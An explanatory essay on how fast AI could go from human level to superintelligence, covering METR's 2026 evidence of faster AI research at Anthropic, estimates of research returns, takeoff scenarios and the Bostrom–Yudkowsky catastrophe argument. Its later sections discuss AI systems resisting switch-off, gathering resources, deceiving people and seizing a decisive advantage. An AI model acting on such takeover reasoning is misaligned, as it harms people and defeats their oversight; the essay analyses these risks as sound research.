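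METR published better evidence about the loop on 5 November 2026, in an assessment of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On the company's own version of the Epoch index, its models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since then. The table shows METR's figures alongside earlier ones from Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models.

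| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's trend, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's trend, with other companies' models added | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

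METR offers two interpretations of the 1.4 figure. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, some of its later speed came from catching up, and 1.4 is the better estimate for AI as a whole. If its rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, making those models look better than they were, 1.4 is too low. A rough check on public models supports the lower figure. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, about 19 points a year, which is 1.3 times the pace since 2024. However, much of that gain came from a single release in November, and the index excludes companies' best internal models.

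The second step is to show that AI caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power that goes into training a model) was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, but believes other causes played a large part in late 2025. If that 80% figure is right, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast, according to calculations by the forecasting group AI Futures. Staff also told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers spoke of "signs of life".

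Anthropic's employees give much larger numbers. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

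Overall AI progress can speed up much less than engineering does. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when engineers work 1.6 times as fast, overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. This is because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. The rest comes from more computing power and data. The same reasoning shows that the polls and METR's estimate need not conflict. If staff were 12 times as fast at half of the work and no faster at the other half, they would complete the whole 1.85 times as fast.

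Outsiders cannot check most of this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's agreement with METR let it redact anything, and that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat reprinted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

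There are reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. According to thezvi, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. But its researchers disagreed about parts of the evidence, and the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Overall, AI has probably made progress noticeably faster at one company, on the sort of work that computers can check.

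### Estimating the returns to research

Whether research in a fully automated laboratory would keep speeding up depends on r, the returns to research effort. Nobody can yet observe a laboratory in which AI does all the research, so researchers estimate r from past research done by people.

The method compares the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. Suppose the computing power needed for a given result halves every six months, so software efficiency doubles twice a year, while the number of researchers doubles once a year. Efficiency then doubles twice for each doubling of research effort, so r is about 2. This is above the threshold of 1, so an automated loop would accelerate. If the number of researchers had instead doubled every four months, r would be about 0.67 and the automated loop would slow down.

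Software efficiency is difficult to measure. The Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found doubling times for training efficiency ranging from 25 days, for systems that play the video game Dota, to 16 months, for systems that recognise images. For language models, the most relevant case, training efficiency had doubled about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. The cost of running them had halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of six months for both training and running efficiency. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1.

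The forecast depends on the choice of six months. If research effort had been doubling every seven months, r would be about 1.2 with the six-month figure, which implies acceleration, but about 0.9 with the eight-month figure for training, which implies fizzling out.

Chan and colleagues use later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of r in three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a loop that slows down. The paper averages the central estimates and assumes that AI does all the research, that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, and that nothing else limits progress. Under these assumptions, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

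The 17-month figure depends on an oddly high value of λ, the exponent on research labour. The estimates imply that λ is 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord's model does not allow λ above 1. If we keep the same r and first doubling but set λ to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, and with λ at 0.5 it takes 44. Progress would still accelerate in each case because r is unchanged, but the date of the tenfold speed-up is much less certain than r alone would suggest.

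The supplementary notes to the paper list further problems. Existing estimates are based on training efficiency, but the size of a digital workforce depends more directly on how efficiently models run. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the number of different authors who published in a field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas it borrowed. Computing power was also growing very fast throughout the period. Some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, reach their full benefit only at large scale, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the growth in computing power. That would make the estimates of r too high for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

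Other errors make the feedback look weaker than it is. Most estimates leave out gains that come after the main training run, such as better tools for agents. They also treat a smarter model as equivalent to more researchers, although no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace a brilliant one. Nobody knows the net effect of all these errors. The evidence makes an accelerating loop somewhat more likely than not once AI does all the work of AI development, provided that the supply of chips doesn't limit it, which it might.

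### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Full automation could supply the equivalent of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one benchmark, models used about half a million tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would do a day's work for 20 million researchers. The estimate allows for a factor of ten either way and assumes that AI able to do expert research would cost no more to run than today's models. Even the low end, two million, is far more than the thousands of people the leading companies employ.

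But most ideas in AI research fail, and finding out which ones work requires experiments that use the same chips. Chan and colleagues argue that extra researchers would still help a great deal, because progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many human researchers today. That is a good reason to think that labour matters now, but it is weaker evidence about a workforce a thousand times larger, because adding researchers helps less when they all have to share the same chips.

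The dispute is over whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can, a million researchers could learn more from each experiment or work out the answer on paper. Otherwise, most of them would be waiting to run experiments.

Forethought argues that better algorithms can ease the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Whether this works depends on how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for a thousand tests a year, each using 1% as much computing power as its largest training run, and researchers then make training ten times as efficient. If tests on models of the old size are still informative enough, the laboratory can now run ten thousand. But if it uses the gain to train a much better flagship model on the same chips, and a useful test still needs 1% of the computing power the flagship uses, it can still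 run only a thousand. In this second case, no efficiency gain relieves the shortage, because the experiments have to scale up with the flagship model.

Chan and colleagues report an analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu which suggests, on the limited data available, that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in size with the largest models. It is an open question whether they must. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the frontier. But they can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and a large digital workforce could look for better ways to do so. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and there are too few measurements to say much more.

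METR's assessment of Anthropic provides limited evidence. Its researchers saw no sign that a shortage of experiments, training compute, data or new algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. But they were not confident in this view, which had changed several times as they received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. More importantly, evidence from a company that keeps acquiring chips cannot show what would happen to one with a fixed stock. The historical estimates of r have the same problem. A direct test would be to hold a research team's computing power constant, give the team many more AI agents, and measure how much more it discovers.

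Chips are one possible obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a shortage of human judgement, if AI agents lack the "taste" to choose good problems, and a shortage of data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have got round the shortage of data by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This approach suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change a training program and measure the result, but it suits biology much less because the feedback comes from slow and expensive physical experiments.

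### A single jump or a loop?

Estimates of r apply to a laboratory where AI does all the work. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback loop is now, while people still do much of it. In their model, as in the simpler equations, acceleration sustains itself if AI's growing usefulness in research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

They calculate that this requires each additional point on Epoch's capability index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Because these gains compound, over 15 points, roughly a year's progress at the pace since 2024, a gain of 15% a point multiplies productivity by eight, and 9% multiplies it by 3.6.

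The 9% could be too high, because engineers' impressions can far exceed the effect on a whole company. It is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that the figure has been rising. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. In the note for METR, two of them called the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

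This is largely compatible with the 22-author paper. Chan and colleagues cite it, agree that the gains have not reached the threshold, and add that newer systems are probably getting close. The research comes from a small group of researchers. Whitfill worked on the estimates of r, the pessimistic analysis of experiments, the economists' paper and METR's assessment of Anthropic. The same people have found evidence on both sides, which is reassuring about their honesty, but because they overlap so much, several findings that seem to support one another may share data and assumptions.

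METR's twofold speed-up came after the economists' calculation and does not overturn it. In the apple-picking comparison, a robot that reaches only the lower branches speeds up the harvest until those branches are bare, and then the pace falls back to that of people on ladders. If the extra apples pay for a taller robot, which picks enough to pay for a taller one still, the harvest keeps getting faster. The two harvests look the same in the first season, so an early speed-up does not show whether there is a feedback loop.

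According to Globaia, three writers at the publication Scheme pointed out that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. They suggest that the jump may have come from one larger training run, with a true speed-up of only 1.2 to 1.5 times. METR's finding that growth in training compute had not accelerated counts against that explanation, but other single causes are possible, such as a new training method. In AI Futures' model, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate if today's pace holds, or four or five years if each gain speeds up the next.

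The two cases should eventually look different. After a jump, Anthropic's models would keep gaining about 29 points a year, whereas in a loop that yearly gain would itself rise, without a matching rise in the growth of staff or chips. A further change will be hard to detect quickly, however. After a year of data, METR could say only that the pace had risen by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.8, and even that estimate required scores from models the public had never used.

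## How fast could takeoff be, and what separates the scenarios?

Even if the recent speed-up at Anthropic is the start of a feedback loop, going from human-level AI to superintelligence could take anything from days to decades. The usual names for takeoff speeds come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries.

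Bostrom's scale measures only how long a takeoff lasts. People who call a takeoff fast often also mean that it would begin with a jump, that AI would have had little effect on the world beforehand, or that one project would achieve it alone. Any of these claims can be true without the others, so writers who use "fast" for all of them often argue about different things.

### What "fast" can mean

Two people who expect the same future can report different takeoff speeds if they measure takeoff between different milestones. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), the researcher Tom Davidson gave odds for two measures. The first runs from the point at which AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to the point at which it can do all of them. He gave a 25% chance that this would take less than a year and a 50% chance that it would take less than three.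 The second runs from 20% to 100% of AI research, and for this he gave chances of 10% and 30%. Both sets of odds come from the same forecast. He expected AI to take over AI research before the rest of the economy, so the second period would start earlier and last longer. The odds are too old to be a guide to present systems.

Takeoff speed is different from when takeoff begins. Human-level AI might arrive in 2028 and take ten years to become superintelligent, or arrive in 2060 and take a week. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* distinguishes speed from timing, and "slow" from "continuous". It suggests that Sam Altman usually means both slow and continuous when he speaks of a slow takeoff.

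Progress is continuous if each system is only a little better than the last. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes a shift in the debate from "fast or slow" to "continuous or discontinuous", but speed is still a separate question because continuous progress can be fast. A capability that doubled every day would rise without any jump and be about a thousand times greater after ten days. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though it has no sudden steps at the scale of a millimetre.

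The scenarios also differ in how capable AI must be before it speeds up research and the economy. It might do so while it is still much worse than people at most work, or have little effect until it is close to human level. *Arguments about fast takeoff* explains why this matters for planning. In the first case, people build the first human-level systems in a world that AI has already changed drastically. In the second, the world looks much as it did in 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

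Finally, whether one project pulls away from the rest or many advance together depends partly on speed. Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader. If both go through the same acceleration and the leader is now moving ten times as fast, that six-month gap may amount to as much as five years of progress at the ordinary pace. Ord thinks recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all contest more likely for this reason.

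### One project or a whole economy

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this last point on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project, possibly a small one, to improve itself from insignificance to overwhelming power within weeks or even hours. Hanson also expected machines to transform the world, but he expected many firms to make the improvements, trading with and copying one another so that none got far ahead.

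Yudkowsky's main analogy was human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated several million years ago, and natural selection kept acting on both in much the same way. Human brains grew to about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and only humans went to the moon. A fairly modest change in design produced an enormous change in ability, without help from a wider economy. Yudkowsky thought a few insights might do the same for a computer program.

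This analogy is weaker than it first appears, because people had modern brains for many tens of thousands of years before they built a rocket. Over that time, they built up a stock of tools and knowledge (the "techne" of Jebari and Lundborg) by trading, teaching and copying. The growth of the brain made this possible, but the moon landing also required an economy that could put those tools and knowledge to use.

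Hanson's main analogy was the history of economic growth. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. The growth rate therefore rose nearly 300-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. A third step of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But farming spread from tribe to tribe, and other countries copied Britain's industrialisation within decades.

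Hanson's predicted takeoff would still be fast in the everyday sense, since an economy that doubled every month would be more than four thousand times as large after a year. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about who would be growing. His forecast is fragile because it extrapolates from three growth rates, the oldest of which is little more than a guess.

Neither man's account matches today's AI industry. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected uploaded human brains to come first, but machine learning overtook them. He also doubted that a few general insights would matter much compared with a large body of detailed knowledge, whereas developers now train one general kind of network on text, code and mathematics. On the other hand, nobody builds a leading model in a basement, because it takes huge data centres and chips from a supply chain that runs through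 several countries. Several companies are also so close to each other that METR could not tell how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration was catching up.

Of the takeoff speeds Yudkowsky forecast, the fastest have held up worst. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days is very unlikely, because computing power is limited and a new leading model takes about three months to train. It adds that the latest language models are arguably already human-level by the standards of the older debate, yet superintelligence has not followed. This is good evidence against an explosion within days of reaching some loosely defined human level. It is much weaker evidence on whether a company could gain a large lead over its rivals later, when AI can do all of its research, and the Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute over that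 question is still open.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over the gradualist side from Hanson and debated Yudkowsky in 2021. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes him as expecting both investment and capability to rise continuously. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is based on world economic output. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicts that output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

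A "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's forecast. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 or 24 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of 19% a year. China's economy grew by about 10% a year during its long boom and took seven years to double. If the world's next four doublings took eight, four, two and one years, the takeoff would count as slow, but output would have grown sixteenfold in 15 years, compared with 94 years at 3% growth.

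Christiano argues that somebody will build slightly worse AI before the most powerful systems, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. That AI would have nearly as large an effect on the economy and on military power, so the world would already be changing very quickly when the most powerful systems arrived. His slow takeoff therefore brings large effects *sooner* than a fast one would, given the same date for superintelligence.

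The first step has usually held in the history of technology, and *Arguments about fast takeoff* names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Below a certain mass of uranium a chain reaction dies out, and above it the reaction can destroy a city, so there was no slightly worse atomic bomb to build first. The dispute with Yudkowsky is over whether intelligence has a similar threshold. AI has not shown one so far. Leading models have improved at different rates over time, but each has done somewhat more than the one before.

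The second step is more doubtful, because an invention affects output only when people use it. Firms have to reorganise, governments have to give permission, and a new technology can even reduce measured output while people learn to work with it. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still fail the test. If AI's share of the economy starts tiny, it might grow smoothly for years without noticeably affecting world output, then dominate it almost at once.

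In a reply on the LessWrong page of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a reader works out when this would happen. The reader assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI output rises from almost nothing to the level of human output. Together with some ordinary growth, this more than doubles the total, so the takeoff counts as slow.

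If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. The economy would then be only about a quarter larger than four years earlier, so the takeoff would count as fast even though AI output had grown smoothly. The test reasonably measures how much warning the economy would give, but not how suddenly AI itself improves. Superintelligence could arrive before weaker systems had spread widely enough to double economic output.

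### Three loops and their delays

The argument so far treats self-improvement as a single process. Davidson and colleagues divide it into three feedback loops, each with its own delay.

In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, although improvements made after training can be much faster. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done by companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories make better chips. A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but producing as many new chips as are already in use takes far longer, perhaps a year at recent rates. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, and the extra chips train AI that designs better robots. New chip factories take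 years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the software loop first, then chip research, then chip production. Software work is entirely digital, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip research is harder to automate because it requires physical experiments, and much of the knowledge it needs passes from master to apprentice at companies other than the AI developers. Chip production also needs good robots, and robotics has advanced slowly. Earlier loops would keep running as later ones joined, so an intelligence explosion could involve software alone, software and chip research, or all three loops.

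| Explosion | Loops it needs | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Months | about 50% | about 12 powers of ten |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months | about 75% | about 18 powers of ten |
| Full-stack | All three | Years | about 90% | about 23 powers of ten, or 32 using all the sun's energy |

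Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software that uses it. It has grown about tenfold a year recently, so twelve powers of ten would be about twelve years of progress at that pace. Davidson and colleagues call their numbers very rough. In estimating the chances, they also assume that AI has fully automated the work in question, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

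The chances rise down the table because the physical loop is in one way the most dependable. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, provided that materials hold out, and any improvement in the robots would add to that growth. The software loop can run fastest, but it is also the most likely to fizzle out, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI adds researchers.

This makes possible a gradual takeoff, which readers of Good and Bostrom seldom discuss and which is one of three scenarios Davidson and colleagues describe. In the gradual scenario, the first two loops are too weak to keep accelerating. A full-stack explosion starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024, speeds up over years as robots expand industry, and eventually doubles effective compute every few months or faster. In the bumpy scenario, a software explosion improves software about a thousandfold and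 then slows, and the hardware loops take over later. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI then shortens the delays in making chips, so progress never noticeably slows.

The loops also affect how many projects take part. A software explosion needs only existing chips, so it would most likely happen in the United States, perhaps inside one company. Better chips would require the cooperation of firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would favour countries that can build quickly, including China and the Gulf states. Yudkowsky's local takeoff and Hanson's economy-wide one could happen one after the other.

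Davidson and colleagues find it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double as often as every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as now. They base this partly on fruit flies, which contain small brains and can multiply at about that rate. A fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, so flies are a very loose guide to how fast chip factories could multiply, and the paper offers the comparison only as a theoretical limit.

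### What the simulations add

For the software loop alone, Davidson and Tom Houlden ran a simulation in 2025 to estimate how much progress an explosion would pack into a year. It starts when AI can do all of the research at an AI company, holds the stock of chips fixed, and draws three uncertain inputs at random many times over. They are

- the initial speed-up of software progress when AI takes over, between 2 and 32 times,
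- the returns to research effort, between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2, and
- the distance to the limits of software, between 6 and 16 powers of ten.

Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would be compressed into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would be. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent overall pace, including the contribution of new chips. Three years of progress is roughly a thousandfold gain in effective compute, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill equate with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The simulation therefore suggests that one more step of that size within a year is somewhat more likely than not, and that three such steps are unlikely.

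This result depends more on the initial speed-up than one would expect from debates about runaway growth. Software efficiency has been improving about threefold a year. If AI made this improvement eight times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, efficiency would grow about 6,500-fold in a year, equivalent to nearly four years of overall progress. If the initial speed-up were only twofold, a year at that pace would bring slightly less than one year of overall progress. Nobody has observed a fully automated laboratory, so the size of the initial speed-up is a matter of judgement, and the 60% figure can be no more reliable than that judgement.

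Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats limits on how much research can run in parallel as a possible reason for delay, even where the simplest model of the software loop predicts an explosion.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the model from one laboratory to a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector raises productivity in others. For example, better chips help software researchers, and better software helps design chips. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second, economic loop. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

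In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. This suggests that a software feedback loop too weak to explode alone might need only a little automation in other sectors to do so. Bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, but much of sceptics' doubt is about whether it would.

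The six-year period begins when software research is fully automated, which hasn't happened, and ends at a point that no real economy can reach, so it is not a forecast for 2032. The calculation is more useful as a comparison with the software-only simulation. It suggests that a takeoff could continue through the wider economy after gains from software alone had run out, over years instead of months.

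### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of a fast software takeoff. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to help build the next. AI makes the company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and about three times as fast by January 2027.

In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027. This is an AI that can do any programming task in AI research as well as the best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher follows in August and a far better one in November. Superintelligence arrives in December, nine months after the superhuman coder. The story then has two endings, one where the company races on and humanity dies out, and another where it slows down and people keep control.

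Each interval is an estimate of how long human researchers would need for that step, divided by AI's expected speed-up. A step that would take people twenty years takes less than ten months if AI does the research 25 times as fast. This method makes the assumptions easy to see, but the human estimates are for inventions that nobody knows how to make. The authors offered the story as a plausible course of events, and at publication their own median dates were already later than the story's.

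A February 2026 self-assessment of AI 2027's forecasts for 2025 found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative forecasts were on schedule. If everything in the scenario happened at 65% of the predicted pace from April 2025, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028 and superintelligence around May 2029. The takeoff between them would last fourteen months instead of nine, so it would still be very fast even though the predicted dates were substantially wrong.

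More recent evidence fits the early part of the scenario better than that grade suggests. The scenario has AI roughly doubling the pace of algorithmic progress by late 2026. That is not far above the 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic that Kokotajlo and Lifland's own group, AI Futures, derived from METR's assessment, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The grades cover only the years before the takeoff, when people still do most of the research, so they can't test the nine-month takeoff that made the scenario famous.

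### The scenarios side by side

The table places each scenario on the four dimensions.

| Scenario | Duration | Smoothness | When acceleration starts | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's fast takeoff | Minutes to days | Abrupt | Around human level | Probably one project |
| Yudkowsky in 2008 | Hours to weeks | Abrupt | When a program can improve itself well | One project, perhaps small |
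| Hanson in 2008 | Output doubles every few weeks or months | A sharp change of pace, then steady growth | When machines can replace most workers | Many firms |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | Years | Continuous | Well before the most powerful AI | Many firms and countries |
| Gradual scenario | Years, with ever shorter doublings | Continuous | When robots can build chip factories | Many countries |
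| Bumpy scenario | Months, then years | A burst, a lull and a second rise | When AI does all AI research | A few companies, later many countries |
| Rapid scenario | Months | Continuous but very steep | When AI does all AI research | A few companies, perhaps one |
| *AI 2027* | Nine months | A series of better models | Gradually from 2026 | One company, with a Chinese rival close behind |

Current evidence bears most directly on when acceleration starts. AI seems to have begun speeding up research while it is still mainly an assistant, which counts against the scenarios at the top of the table, where little happens until a machine reaches some threshold. This early speedup fits both Christiano's account and *AI 2027*, which agree about the early years but differ over whether weaker systems will transform the economy before stronger ones replace them. Christiano expects economic statistics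 to show the change years before superintelligence, whereas in *AI 2027* AI goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence before statisticians could record even one year of the transition.

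## How would a fast takeoff lead to catastrophe?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the best-known account of how a fast takeoff could cause harm. Such an account is needed because a machine would not hurt anyone just by going from human level to superintelligence in nine months.

### The Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument

Thorstad sets out their argument in a few steps. Numbered, and with a note on where speed matters, it goes like this:

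1. Self-improving AI will pass from about human level to superintelligence in anything from minutes to years. (This is the claim about speed.)
2. Because the change is so quick, a single project will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. (This needs speed.)
3. A machine of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis. (It does not need speed.)
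4. Almost any final goal would give a machine reason to protect itself, gather resources and resist interference. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. (It does not need speed.)
5. Therefore, unless people take strong corrective measures, a superintelligence with harmful aims may soon bring about an existential catastrophe. (Speed leaves less time for the measures.)

Thorstad's doubts about growth apply to the first premise. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) raises a different doubt about that premise in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* He grants that some programs now improve parts of themselves. AlphaEvolve, for instance, finds better algorithms, including some that help train its own language model. But he thinks improving components under human direction is radically different from a self-sustaining process. He compares the problem to the chemical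 synthesis of life, where seventy years of work have produced many of the components but no living cell.

The comparison fails because chemists have only the parts of a cell, whereas an AI company already has a working system of people and machines that keeps producing better models. The machines are doing a growing share of the work, and a fast takeoff doesn't require them to do all of it. Klainerman has another objection that is harder to answer. Present systems pursue objectives that people supply, and he asks what objective could have led a machine to discover calculus or evolution. If superintelligence depends on new ideas of that order, and machines can't have them, progress will still depend on people.

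One objection to the claim about a decisive strategic advantage is that rivals are usually close behind. Bostrom accepts that a slower takeoff would give them more time to compete. The reply is that faster-than-exponential growth increases the leader's relative advantage. If the leader's capability follows the hyperbola with p = 2, it is inversely proportional to the time left before the asymptote. With two years left, the leader would be only about 1.1 times as capable as a rival three months behind on the same curve. With three months left it would be twice as capable, and with one week left, fourteen times. On an exponential curve, the ratio would stay constant.

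A rival can also catch up by copying. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months, and they think the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power. But four months would mean far more progress during a fast takeoff than it does today.

One objection to the orthogonality thesis, which Thorstad raises as a possibility, is that a more intelligent machine would reason better about morality and so behave better, provided it has a suitable motive to be moral. That condition leaves the thesis mostly intact, since a machine could understand morality without being motivated by it, just as a skilled fraudster understands honesty and uses the knowledge to seem honest. A separate weakness of the thesis is that it covers only what goals a machine *could* have, not what goals it is likely to have, so the argument also needs a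 claim about training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the usual one. Developers have relied on people to notice and penalise bad behaviour, which stops working once people can no longer recognise or understand what the system is doing wrong.

Instrumental convergence is plausible as a claim about what is useful to a machine. Whether it wants to cure malaria or win at chess, it will do better if nobody switches it off and if it has more computers. But it could trade or ask for what it needs, which most people find easier than seizing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems with some freedom to pursue their goals openly would have less incentive to deceive people and seize power. Allowing that freedom might work while people and AI systems need each other. However, a machine with a decisive strategic advantage could take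 what it wanted at little risk. So the danger is greatest when one system is far ahead, although instrumental convergence itself doesn't depend on takeoff speed.

Thorstad also emphasises how strong the conclusion is. Financial disasters, manipulation and misfired weapons would not amount to an existential catastrophe. He notes growing agreement that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everybody would probably fall far short of one. One answer is that a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, would still be there afterwards to look for survivors or prevent them from regaining power. But this assumes that the machine can act on a large scale in the physical world, which the five steps do not show.

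Rejecting the first two steps would not make a machine's aims any safer. But Thorstad says that anyone who still expected a catastrophe would also have to show that AI could come to dominate the world without a sudden lead, that it would be powerful enough to destroy humanity, and that people need to act now rather than later.

### What speed adds

A fast takeoff is dangerous because some things would speed up much more than others. If everything sped up by the same factor, history would take the same course, only sooner. Ord, citing Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), expects recursive self-improvement to accelerate the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. AI capabilities would advance faster than technical safety research, deliberation inside the company developing the AI, and society's ability to understand and respond.

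MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by squeezing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. The president's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. Living through the compressed century would be like being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day while technology advanced at its normal pace. AI advisers might help leaders think faster, but the leaders would still have human brains, and elections and treaties would still take months or years.

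A fast takeoff would also leave less opportunity to learn from weaker systems. Ord points out that larger jumps between models would deprive society of the chance to see what moderately powerful AI does wrong. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and a company releases a model every three months, each model uses about 1.8 times as much as the last. If growth were ten times as fast on the same release schedule, each would use more than 300 times as much as the last. Deception that was easy to catch in one model might be skilful in the next. The company could keep the jumps at 1.8 times by releasing models more often, but outsiders would then have only about nine days to study each model before the next.

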